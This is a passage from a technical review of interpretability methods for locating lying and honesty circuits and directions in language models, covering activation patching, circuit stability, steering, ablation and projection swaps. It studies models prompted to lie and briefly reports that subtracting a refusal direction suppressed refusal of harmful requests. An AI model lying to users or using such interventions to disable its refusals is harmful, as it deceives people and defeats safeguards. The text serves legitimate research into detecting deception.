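Yavuz's second experiment illustrates what a fallback looks like. It used questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Small models often stop after the first step and answer "France", so this wrong answer is a natural default. Yavuz selected one group of 12 neurons to patch with activations from the first-step question, and another to zero. Across three models, patching typically raised the logit of the first-step answer by 4.1 and lowered that of the correct answer by 3.7. Zeroing lowered the correct answer's logit by 5.4 but raised the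 first-step answer's by only 2.7. In Qwen3-1.7B, zeroing raised it by only 0.5, so the first-step answer won mainly because the correct answer's logit had fallen sharply.

Patching also has this problem. When Yavuz patched the first group with activations from an unrelated two-step question, the logit difference still fell by 85% to 92%, depending on the model. Much of the effect therefore came from losing the right information rather than from inserting the matching first-step answer.

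For lying, one could separate the two explanations with questions whose true answer in context differs from the familiar one. The prompt might describe a novel in which the capital of Australia is Perth, and ask for the capital in the novel. An honest model should answer "Perth", and a lying one should name another city. If ablating the heads removes only the lie, the answer will be "Perth". If it disrupts the prompt's influence more generally, the answer is likely to be "Canberra". One would first have to confirm that the intact model answers "Perth" when told to be honest and avoids it when told to lie.

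Patching activations from a lying run into an honest one is also informative, because damage to the honest run should not produce systematic lies. With one of Campbell and colleagues' lying prompts, this patching brought accuracy on statements about companies close to zero. Merely erasing information would have left accuracy near 50%, and a fallback to honest answers cannot explain the drop either.

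### Other samples, other circuits

Even with a good replacement value, the circuit found by patching depends on the prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact patching scores for the connections in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP, a gradient approximation of patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

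They then repeated the search for a circuit on 100 resampled datasets for each of three language tasks, in GPT-2 small and two versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. If lists of 46 heads varied as much, two of them would share about 33 heads.

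Changing the settings had a larger effect. On one task, Méloux and colleagues changed how they combined scores across prompts and what they inserted in place of a connection. The new circuit's overlap with the median one was only 0.086, yet each circuit gave the model's own answer on about four prompts in five. The low overlap is partly due to size, since circuits with 10 and 28 connections could not have overlapped by more than 0.36. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

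Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, offer a partial defence. They improved the gradient-based scores by weighting each step by how far the activation actually moved. The resulting circuits were at least as stable under resampling as the standard method's, and often more stable. They also examined the extreme faithfulness scores that some prompts produce. In one case, the error rose from 0.27 for a circuit of 31 connections to around 80 as the circuit grew. Such scores mostly come from a denominator close to zero and do not show that the circuit has failed.

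The wording of the prompts was a harder problem. When GPT-2 small had to match a verb to its subject, the sentence patterns fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. In one example, Wu and colleagues found that the same circuit patch favoured plural verbs in one sentence and singular verbs in another. Méloux and colleagues had found an average overlap of 0.80 between circuits for paraphrased prompts, but they did not paraphrase the prompts for the verb task.

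Wu and colleagues conclude that finding one comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible, since people can phrase a task in endlessly many ways. This goes beyond their evidence, which comes from small models and simple tasks. Still, it means that a list of heads found with one lying instruction is a hypothesis about which heads matter under other instructions. Campbell and colleagues' uneven results with different wordings also support this.

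### Several circuits for one behaviour

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for different circuits in GPT-2 that do the same task, completing sentences with the right name. They ran a search for one circuit, then repeated it with a penalty for reusing that circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, about 4% of the model each, and both completed every sentence correctly with all other connections set to zero. They shared only 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%.

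Removing the first circuit lowered accuracy to 46%, about chance for a choice between two names, even though 93% of the second circuit's connections were still in place. So the model doesn't seem to contain two complete mechanisms, either of which would be enough. Either the few connections the circuits share are crucial, or the rest of the network interferes with the second circuit. Zeroing more than 95% of a model's connections also creates a very unusual state, in which a trained search may assemble a route that the intact model doesn't use. The experiment shows that perfect accuracy and a small size are not enough to single out one circuit.

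Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons and found, on a smaller scale, that the set that changes an answer is often not unique. The whole group changed the answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of them, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of 15 cases where the model's original preference was weak and in 4 of 13 where it was strong, although Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the data. If lying is similar, sets of heads found using statements the model is uncertain about will be the least likely to be unique.

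Researchers disagree about how much it matters when several explanations of a model's behaviour meet the same causal criteria. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found many such explanations that were incompatible with each other, but acknowledges that uniqueness may be unnecessary if an explanation predicts or controls behaviour well enough. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits with different structures were functionally interchangeable in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, which would make the differences superficial. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested circuits produced by different but defensible analysis choices and found that they were not interchangeable. Similar accuracy on one task therefore doesn't prove that two circuits do the same thing. Checking this requires exchanging the circuits or comparing their outputs on new inputs.

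### How much the standard controls can show

Random sets are the most common control. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns the comparison into a statistical test, with a null hypothesis such as, for example, that the candidate is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits. If that were true, the candidate would be more faithful than all of 29 randomly drawn circuits with a probability of at most 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, so this result is enough to reject the hypothesis at the 5% level. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) used this kind of test on a name-completion circuit containing 0.4% of the model's nodes. The circuit was more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits, even when those contained up to about 60% of the nodes.

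Such a result rules out luck, but most random sets have little effect, so they are easy to beat. Gong and colleagues' control is stricter because the alternative sets do comparable damage. A control for a patch should also match the size of the change in activation. Fonseca Rivera and Africa did this when they added a predicted signal directly to the last layer. The signal produced a detection probability of 0.50, the same as ordinary steering, while random noise of equal size produced 0.31.

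Testing on new prompts guards against a selection that fits only the prompts used in the search, but a systematic error will recur on the new prompts too, as it did with Yavuz's 12 neurons.

Agreement between different interventions is stronger evidence if they don't share a weakness. Ahmad and colleagues found that the same units responded when they replaced their graded doses with a trained change to the weights' singular values, which used no true or false labels. But patching and its gradient approximation use the same pairs of activations, so if the prompts are badly matched, both will point to the same wrong heads.

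A claim that certain heads make a model lie should pass at least these checks:

| Check | Failure it excludes | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the heads found, then test all the others again | A backup that looked idle | No other head's effect grows much, or the circuit now includes those that do |
| Measure each head's signed effect in both the honest and the lying run | A counterweight mistaken for a source of lies | The head's role is the same in both runs |
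| Replace zeros with activations from the same question under a neutral instruction | Damage from an unnatural value | The lie still disappears |
| Ask about facts that hold only in the prompt, and patch lying activations into honest runs | A fallback to the familiar answer | The model gives the answer that is true in context, and the reverse patch produces lies well beyond chance |
| Compare with at least 29 random sets matched in number, depth, size of the change and general damage | An effect that any similar disturbance would have | The chosen heads beat all of them |
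| Test new questions, topics and wordings of the instruction | A circuit specific to one template | The effect persists for each wording separately |
| Repeat the search on 100 resamples and with other reasonable settings | A list that depends on the sample or the method | Average overlap above 0.8, with the unstable heads marked |
| Search again while penalising the heads already found | A false claim to have found the only circuit | No other set works equally well, or the claim is only that these heads are sufficient |

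## How does a patch yield a concept direction?

Patching heads changes the answer, but it also changes the residual stream in every later layer. That change is a vector, and a researcher can record it. If the patch makes a lying model answer honestly, the average change over many statements is a candidate for an honesty direction. The construction takes five steps:

1. Run the model on a lying prompt and store the residual stream at a layer after the patched heads, usually at the last position before the answer.
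2. Run the same prompt again, this time patching in the circuit's activations from the matching honest run, and store the stream at the same place.
3. Subtract the unpatched stream from the patched one.
4. Repeat this for many statements and average the differences.
5. Divide the average by its length.

For statement i, the difference is

δ(i) = h(i, patched) − h(i, lying)

The direction is d / |d|, where d is the average of δ(i) over all statements. The division comes after averaging because scaling each difference to length 1 first would give a statement that the patch hardly affected as much weight as one whose answer it reversed. The length |d| is also worth keeping because it measures how large a change the patch normally produces.

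### What the heads write and how the network responds

Because the residual stream is a sum, the change splits exactly into what the patched heads write themselves and what other components do in response:

δ = direct + response

direct = Σ O · (z(honest) − z(lying)), summed over the patched heads

response = Σ (output in patched run − output in lying run), summed over the unpatched components up to the chosen layer

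Here z is a head's activation, and O is the head's part of the attention layer's output matrix. O converts z into a vector that the layer can add to the stream. *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?* (2026) takes the difference between a head's output on a recording and its output on silence, and converts it into a vector in the stream in the same way.

The formula has only two terms because everything before the first patched head is identical in the two runs. The split holds even though the model is nonlinear, because it only groups the terms of a sum. Computing the direct part requires only the ordinary honest and lying runs, but computing the response also requires the patched run.

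Suppose the stream has three numbers. The first reflects honesty, the second something unrelated that head A carries, and the third the wording of the prompt.

| Component | Lying run | Patched run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A (patched) | (−1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Head B (patched) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Later MLP | (−1, 0, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |
| Everything else | (0, 0, −2) | (0, 0, −2) | (0, 0, 0) |
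| Whole stream | (−2, 0, −2) | (2, 0, −2) | (4, 0, 0) |

The direct part is (3, 1, 0) and the response is (1, −1, 0). The MLP strengthens the change towards honesty and cancels the unrelated one, so the total direction differs slightly from the one the heads wrote. In a real model, the response could instead add something unrelated.

The dot product of a component's change with the final direction measures how much the component contributes along that direction. In the example, head A contributes 2, head B contributes 1 and the MLP contributes 1, for a total of 4. Saurez and colleagues use this additive property to score components. They distinguish a component's direct importance from its total importance, which includes its influence on later components. In the example, head A's total importance would include part of the MLP's contribution.

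The response of later components can account for a patch's whole effect. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed a model a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a particular shape, such as a star. Patching 16 heads at the word that named the shape made the model answer with the letter from a different panel, the one the patch specified, in 85.9% of cases. The patch had no direct effect at the answer position, because the patched heads wrote nothing there. Another 16 heads carried the information to that position. When the researchers kept the patch but let those heads read their original values, the original answer returned in 99.8% of cases.

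Lying in Llama-2-70b-chat seems to be a similar case. When Campbell and colleagues patched their 46 heads at the last position only, accuracy barely rose, so the heads' output there explains little of the effect. Most of the effect must come through later heads that attend to the earlier positions, and a direction made only from the patched heads' output at the last position would miss it.

Cheng and colleagues derive how a later head responds when someone adds the same vector to the residual stream at every position. If the head's attention pattern stays the same, the head passes the vector through its weights and writes the result, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the prompt. The weights fix the direction of this part of the response and the prompt affects only its size, so averaging across prompts doesn't cancel it. A patch changes the stream differently at each position and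 may also change the attention pattern, so the head's response to a patch may not have a fixed direction.

A steering vector added near the end of the network passes through few remaining components. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) compared vectors added just before the attention in a late layer with vectors added just after it. Both worked equally well, which suggests that attention in that layer contributed little and that the vectors acted on the output directly and through the MLP.

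### The closest published work

No published study of lying appears to have derived a direction from the difference between patched and unpatched runs. Campbell and colleagues measured only how their patches changed the answers, and *Can LLMs Lie?* derived its directions from pairs of honest and lying prompts. The evidence for the steps this construction combines therefore comes from other methods.

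The closest precedent for the subtraction is work by Fonseca Rivera and Africa. They added concept vectors to the residual stream at layer 28 of a model they had trained to detect such additions, recorded how the stream changed at layer 41, and averaged the changes over many concepts. The change at layer 41 differed substantially from the vector they had added. Inserting their predicted version of the change directly at layer 41 worked as well as ordinary steering, but inserting the original vector there gave a detection probability of only 0.326, little better than random noise. This is good evidence that the model's response to an intervention can matter more than the intervention itself. However, they added a vector rather than patching attention heads, and they studied a behaviour they had trained into the model.

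The precedent for the direct part is a study of refusal, *Refusal mechanisms: initial experiments with Llama-2-7b-chat*, which used 16 requests for instructions to make something harmful and 16 for something harmless. Patching activations from harmful requests into harmless ones identified six heads that could induce refusal. The researchers took the difference between each head's average outputs on the two sets, found that the six differences were similar, and averaged them into one direction. Adding this direction at the same token position made the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it could suppress refusal of harmful ones.

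### How it differs from a difference of means

The usual way to compute an honesty direction is to subtract the average stream under lying prompts from the average under honest prompts. This difference contains the patch direction plus whatever the patch didn't change:

honest − lying = (patched − lying) + (honest − patched)

In the three-number example, suppose the stream in the honest run is (3, 0, 2). The difference between the honest and lying runs is then (5, 0, 4), while the patch produces a change of (4, 0, 0). The remainder, (1, 0, 4), comes mostly from the different wording of the two prompts and partly from heads outside the circuit that also promote honesty. The cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.78, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

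The patched and lying runs have the same prompt, so most traces of its wording cancel out. But the patched heads' activations come from the honest run, so they also carry any information those heads took from the honest prompt. If that prompt is more polite, for example, a head may pass on the politeness too. *LocUS* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) argues that, in steering, a difference of means captures every difference between the two sets of examples, and that computing it only within selected heads doesn't prevent this.

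They tested this by reducing toxic output in Mistral-7B. Steering 42 selected heads along their full mean differences lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 0.620 to 0.612. Restricting the change in each head to directions associated with relevant words gave a score of 0.621. The gap is small, and steering along the full mean differences also removed more of the toxicity, so it may have lowered the score only because it was a stronger intervention.

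A difference of means is the extreme case of a patch direction, in which the entire residual stream is patched and measured at the same layer. The patched stream then equals the honest one, so the remainder is zero. Patching a smaller circuit can exclude more of the difference between the prompts, but it can also miss more of what other components contribute to honesty.

### What averaging isolates

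In true/false experiments, the patch both makes the model honest and changes its answer from "False" to "True" or the reverse. Averaging over a balanced set of statements can separate these two effects.

Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let a be the vector that the stream contains when the model is about to answer "True", with −a for "False". A lying model gives the wrong answer, so its stream contains −ta. After a successful patch, the stream contains +ta, so this part changes by 2ta. Suppose the patch also adds a vector u, the change towards honesty, which is the same for every statement. The total change is then

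δ = u + 2ta

The difference is u + 2a for a true statement and u − 2a for a false one. If half the statements are true, the average difference is u, because the 2a terms cancel out. Multiplying each difference by t before averaging cancels u instead and leaves 2a, the direction of the answer "True".

With 70% true statements, the average of t is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the plain average is u + 0.8a. If a is twice as long as u and perpendicular to it, the cosine similarity between this average and u is only 0.53, and the supposed honesty direction consists mostly of the answer "True". Weighting by t also mixes u and a, giving 0.4u + 2a. Taking separate averages over the true and false statements solves both problems, because half the sum of the two averages is u and half their difference is 2a, whatever the proportion of true statements.

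Drawing 200 statements at random from a balanced set typically puts the average of t about 0.07 away from zero, which leaves about 0.14a in the result. Using exactly 100 of each kind avoids this.

Balancing true and false statements also fails to cancel a if the patch works better on one kind. If the patch reverses the answer for a share p of true statements and a share q of false ones, and doesn't change the other answers, the balanced average is u + (p − q)a. With success rates of 90% and 70%, the average still contains 0.2a. A preference for the word "False", which Campbell and colleagues found under several lying prompts, could cause such a difference. One should therefore report the patch's success rate separately for true and false statements.

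The model's own estimate of whether the statement is true cancels out if it forms before the patched heads. We can write that estimate as tb, where b is the direction of truth. An honest run then contains t(b + a) and a lying run contains t(b − a), so the difference between true and false statements points along b + a in honest runs and b − a in lying runs. These directions are nearly parallel where b is much longer than a, and nearly opposite where a is much longer than b, which would explain the reversal between early and late layers that Campbell and colleagues and Yang and colleagues observed. The patch leaves tb unchanged, so weighting the patch's changes by t gives 2a, with no b term.

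Questions with open answers have no t to balance. If the patch changes "Melbourne" to "Canberra", δ contains u plus the difference between those two answers. Over many different questions, these differences tend to average out, but anything the false answers have in common remains. If a model tends to lie by naming famous cities, the average will also contain a shift away from famous cities.

Interpreting u as the change towards honesty is also an assumption. Averaging isolates whatever the patch changes in the same way for every statement, which might be honesty, a weaker response to the system prompt, or the polite tone of the honest prompt. Averaging over more statements cannot separate these.

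### Principal components and probes

Instead of averaging the differences, one can apply principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a standard way to extract a concept from pairs of contrasting inputs. Applied to the changes from a patch, it can find the wrong direction, because the analysis normally begins by subtracting the average, which here is u. What remains is +2a for true statements and −2a for false ones, so the first component is the answer direction. Without the subtraction, if u and a are perpendicular, the first component is u only if u is more than twice as long as a.

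A probe gives another direction because it is trained to separate two groups as well as possible, so it gives more weight to features that vary little within each group. Suppose the patch changes the stream by (2, 1) on average, and the two numbers vary independently across statements with variances of 4 and 0.25. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for fitting such a probe, divides each change by its variance, which gives (0.5, 4). The probe therefore relies mostly on the second number, even though the patch changes the first one more, and the angle between the two directions is about 56 degrees.

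Fonseca Rivera and Africa compared several of these methods on concept vectors in Gemma 2 9B. The table shows how closely each method's vector matched the difference of means, and how often a model trained to detect differences of means also detected that vector when all the vectors had the same length.

| Method | Cosine with difference of means | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1.00 | 89% |
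| Logistic regression probe | 0.86 | 91% |
| Support vector machine | 0.80 | 89% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

The detection rates partly reflect the training, so they don't show which vector best represents a concept. The cosines indicate that the direction found for a concept depends heavily on the method. A direction that separates two groups well can also work poorly for changing behaviour. In *Centered Ablation* (2026), the direction that best distinguished the two conditions was the least effective one to remove from the last layer.

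### Directions built from selected heads

Several methods also choose heads and turn their output into a vector, but they differ in how they choose and what they average:

| Vector | How the heads are chosen | What goes into the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Patch direction | Effect of patching them | Change in the later stream |
| Function vector | Effect of patching them | Sum of the heads' average outputs |
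| Concept vector | Similar output for the same concept in different formats | Sum of the heads' average outputs |
| Inference-time intervention | Accuracy of a probe on each head | A separate mean difference for each head |

Todd, Li and colleagues introduced function vectors in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). They gave models examples of a simple task, such as words paired with their opposites, and averaged each head's output at the last token. They then inserted each average into a run with shuffled example answers and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They summed the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects, 10 in GPT-J and 100 in Llama 2 70B, and added the sum to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model. The table gives GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks.

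| Vector added | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| Average of the whole stream | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| Function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |

Choosing heads by their causal effect mattered most when the prompt contained no examples. The vectors lost most of their effect when Todd and colleagues added them in late layers, which suggests that they work by triggering computations in later layers. The response part of a patch direction, unlike the direct part, includes this kind of effect.

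A function vector is computed without subtraction, so it contains everything the heads write on average, including what they would write under any prompt. To study lying, one could compute a function vector from honest runs and another from lying runs. Subtracting the lying vector from the honest one gives exactly the average direct part of the patch direction.

Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, compared function vectors with vectors taken from differences in the whole stream. In Llama 2-Chat 7B, function vectors did better on precise tasks such as naming a country's capital, and whole-stream vectors did better on broad changes such as making a text less toxic. Function vectors worked best on tasks where the top 20 heads had a large combined effect. The comparison wasn't entirely even, since the researchers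 tuned the strength of the whole-stream vectors and added them at every layer. Still, the results suggest that a direction from a few dozen heads may work better for true/false questions, where those heads have a large effect, than for deception in longer text.

The heads with the largest effect when patched may not be those that represent a concept most generally. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations, such as opposites and plurals, using open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. They ranked heads by the effect of patching them and, separately, by how similar their outputs were for the same relation, regardless of format. In all four models, the two top-five lists had no heads in common. In Llama 3.1 70B, the two top-100 lists shared only six.

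Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when they came from different question formats. In one test of that model, the vector for opposites from English questions raised the probability of "sweet" as the opposite of "salty" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French questions mostly raised the probability of parts of French words, and the one from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. In all three cases, concept vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, although they generally had weaker effects than function vectors when the formats matched.

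This is a reason for caution in the study of lying, because researchers found the 46 heads using a single question format. Their patch direction might represent "give the true answer to a true/false question" and not apply to open questions.

But low similarity between two vectors doesn't prove that they do different things. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) computed vectors for 12 tasks in six models, using eight differently worded templates for each task. Each vector was the average stream with examples minus the average stream without them. The vectors transferred well to other templates on the tasks where they worked best. Once the task was known, cosine similarity hardly helped predict which transfers would succeed. Opiełka and colleagues' evidence is stronger than a comparison of angles because they also showed that vectors from different formats produced different words.

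One can choose heads with less compute by measuring how much each head's output differs between two conditions. Pandey ranks each head by the length of O · (average z in one condition − average z in the other), which is the length of its direct contribution. Patching gave a similar ranking in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Pandey computed the directions separately, by difference of means. When models agreed or disagreed with an opinion, they used many of the same heads as for factual errors, but those heads wrote along a nearly perpendicular direction, with a cosine below 0.14 in absolute value. Specifying a direction therefore requires the contrast as well as the list of heads.

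*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) ranked heads in two ways, by their direct effect on the output and by a gradient estimate of their total effect, and steering worked about equally well with either ranking. But its random control used half of all heads, so the selected sets were probably also large, and large sets overlap more easily than small ones.

*IDEEA* (2026) describes the usual procedure for inference-time intervention, which fits a linear probe to each head, keeps the heads whose probes are most accurate on held-out data, and shifts each one along its own mean difference, scaled by how much the head's activations vary in that direction. This selection avoids heads that contain no information about the concept, but may keep heads whose information no later component uses. In Tallini and colleagues' tests, the method reduced toxicity by 57% in Mistral-7B and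 raised it by 38% in another 7-billion-parameter model.

### Which layer to use

The direction also depends on the layer where one measures the change. Right after the last patched head, it consists mostly of what the heads wrote. In later layers, it contains more of the network's response to the patch, and near the output it may contain little except the answer.

Patching can help choose the layer from which to take a direction. *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared prompts containing good or bad news with the same neutral prompts, such as "I just received an email about my PhD program today." Venkatesh patched the whole residual stream one layer at a time to find where the news had the largest effect on the reply. The direction was the normalised average difference between the news and neutral runs at the median of the best layers. Bad news had its largest effect 14% to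 27% of the way through the models, and good news 53% to 66%. A direct comparison of good and bad news would not have shown this difference in depth. A neutral prompt could help in studying lying, since instructions to lie and to be honest may also act at different depths.

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) computes a candidate vector at every layer, uses attribution patching to estimate how much adding each one would change the next token's distribution, and keeps the vectors with the largest effects.

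The best layer for changing an answer can be far from the layer where the answer becomes visible. Nadaf's vectors worked best when added in layers 2 to 8, while the logit lens revealed the right answers only in layers 28 to 32. Measuring the change from a patch at several layers between the patched heads and the output, and testing the direction from each, is therefore sensible.

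## How can one tell what the direction stands for?

A vector that separates lying runs from honest ones could represent the instruction to lie, whether the statement is true, or the word the model is about to say. It may also represent none of these, and change the answer only because adding any large vector disrupts the computation.

In a true/false experiment, the truth value, the instruction and the answer are easy to confuse because any two of them determine the third. Under an honest prompt, the answer always matches the truth value, so honest runs alone can't separate the two. An experiment therefore needs honest and deceptive prompts, each with true and false statements. The table shows how the model should answer when a researcher adds a vector that means "this is true", "be honest" or "say True", assuming the vector is strong enough to override the model's own value.

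| Meaning of the added vector | Honest, true statement | Honest, false statement | Lying, true statement | Lying, false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector added | True | False | False | True |
| "This is true" | True | True | False | False |
| "Be honest" | True | False | True | False |
| "Say True" | True | True | True | True |

Only the "be honest" vector makes the lying model answer correctly on both true and false statements. The other two vectors raise its accuracy from 0 to 50% on a balanced set, as would a disturbance that made it guess. A rise to about half therefore can't distinguish between the readings unless the researcher reports accuracy on true and false statements separately.

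### Steering in measured doses

Steering adds αr to the residual stream, where r is the direction and α sets the dose. *Can LLMs Lie?* steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in layers 10 to 15, with a separate vector for each layer. Each vector was the first principal component of the differences between 200 pairs of lying and honest prompts. The table shows the results with the vectors oriented towards honesty. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and dashes mark doses with no stated result.

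| Dose | Honest answers when told to lie | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0% | – |
| −0.5 | – | 57.1% |
| 0 | 20% | 61.3% |
| +0.5 | – | 59.4% |
| +1.0 | 60% | 59.7% |

The effect reverses with the sign of the dose, whereas general disruption would tend to push the answers the same way for either sign. The rise to 60% is more informative than the fall, because a damaged model could also stop giving correct answers. The side effects are small, though half a dose towards lying reduced accuracy on MMLU more than a full dose towards honesty did.

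The researchers also compared the steered runs with ordinary ones. Along the two main components of variation, steering moved the lying runs part of the way towards the truthful ones, and later layers moved them further without more steering. Random damage would be unlikely to do that. However, they warn that the vector doesn't point straight at the truthful runs, so much stronger steering may make the answers worse instead of more honest.

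*From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) defines a truth direction partly by whether it flips steadily more answers as α increases. The three rates in the table meet this criterion, but testing more values of α would show whether the effect grows smoothly and where it begins to break down.

A smooth curve still wouldn't identify the concept, since a vector for any of the three meanings could produce one. *Can LLMs Lie?* also paired a lying prompt, an instruction to describe the capital of France "but intentionally state that it is Berlin", with an honest one, an instruction to describe it factually, so the resulting vector may partly represent saying what the prompt dictates. One could check this by applying the vector to prompts that dictate something harmless, such as the wording of a greeting, and seeing whether the model stops complying.

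### Random directions of equal length

The most direct way to rule out general disruption as the cause of the effect is to add random vectors of the same length at the same layers. In a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, such as Llama-3.1-8B's, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with the tested direction, so it has almost no component along that direction. If random vectors make the model equally honest, the tested direction has no special role.

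Like random sets of heads, random vectors may be too weak a control, because they mostly miss the directions along which activations normally vary. A stricter control uses vectors from other contrasts between prompts, such as formal and informal instructions, scaled to the same length. The main experiments in *Can LLMs Lie?* compare the honesty vector with its opposite, but not with either of these controls.

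### Removing the direction

Directional ablation tests whether the model depends on a direction. For a direction r of length 1 and a stream x, it computes

x' = x − r(r·x)

The dot product r·x, called the projection, measures how far x extends along r. With x = (2, 4) and r = (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 4.4. Subtracting 4.4 times r from x gives x' = (2, 4) − 4.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.64, 0.48). The projection of x' is zero, and the part of x perpendicular to r is unchanged.

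If r carries the instruction, ablating it should make the honest and lying prompts lead to the same answers. If r carries the truth value or the answer, the model should no longer be able to tell true statements from false ones under either prompt. So ablation can distinguish the instruction from the other two readings, and it rules out directions that correlate with lying but have no effect on the output.

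Setting the projection to zero, like zeroing a neuron, may move it outside its normal range in both honest and lying runs. Setting it to the midpoint between the honest and lying averages would remove the difference without this side effect.

Yu and colleagues used ablation to test whether truth occupies more than one dimension. They looked for cones, each made up of all the sums of non-negative multiples of several mutually perpendicular vectors. They trained the perpendicular vectors by gradient descent to meet three goals. Adding a vector had to make the model answer "Yes" to false statements, removing it had to make the model answer "No" to true ones, and both had to leave replies to unrelated instructions unchanged.

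They then drew 64 random vectors from each cone. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers that became wrong after the intervention for each number of dimensions.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
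| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that at least five dimensions mediate truth in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. This shows that more than one direction controls these answers, but not that the directions stand for truth. Every prompt asked for factual answers, so "true" and "Yes" always coincided. Five ways of suppressing the word "Yes" would pass the same test, and a model that answered "No" to everything after ablation would also score 100%.

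Adding the same vectors under a lying prompt would help to show whether they stand for truth or for the answer "Yes". When told to lie about a false statement, the model normally says "Yes". Adding a vector for truth should change this answer to "No", while adding a vector for "Yes" should not change it.

### Swapping projections between runs

A swap changes the stream only along r, and only to a value that occurs in another run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the formula, which in the notation used here is

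x' = x(target) + (r·x(source) − r·x(target)) r

Swapping the value along the direction between two runs avoids choosing an arbitrary strength, as steering does, or an arbitrary zero, as ablation does. It can also separate all three possible meanings of the direction, because any two of the four combinations of prompt and statement share exactly one property. If the direction stands for that shared property, the swap should have no effect.

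| Source run | Target run | What they share | The swap has no effect if r stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, true statement | Lying, true statement | Truth value | Truth value |
| Honest, true statement | Lying, false statement | Answer "True" | Answer |
| Lying, false statement | Lying, true statement | Instruction | Instruction |

An honesty direction should therefore change the answer in the first two rows but not in the last. A direction that changes the answer in all three probably mixes several meanings.

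### The subspace illusion

Even a successful swap can point to a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose a component's activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 in honest runs and −1 in lying runs, but no later component reads it. The second is 0 in every run, but later components would add 10 to the logit difference for each unit it increased. In the lying run, the activation is (−1, 0) and the logit difference is −6.

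The direction r = (1, 1)/√2 lies halfway between the two axes. The projection onto r is 0.71 in the honest run and −0.71 in the lying run. Multiplying the difference of 1.41 by r gives (1, 1), so the swap turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1).

| What the researcher swaps into the lying run | Activation | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −6 |
| First number | (1, 0) | −6 |
| Second number | (−1, 0) | −6 |
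| Both numbers | (1, 0) | −6 |
| Projection on r | (0, 1) | +4 |

Swapping along r makes the model honest, although replacing the whole activation has no effect. The first number differs between the runs, and the swap transfers part of that difference to the second number, which affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first number disconnected and the second dormant. The resulting activation, (0, 1), does not occur in either run.

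Researchers found such a case in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They swapped activations between sentences that mention the two names in opposite orders, which should make the model choose the wrong name. They used gradient descent to find the directions along which this swap had the greatest effect, one in the hidden activations of an MLP and one in the residual stream. If the swap reduces the model's preference for the right name by more than 100%, the model now prefers the wrong name on average.

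| What they swapped | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
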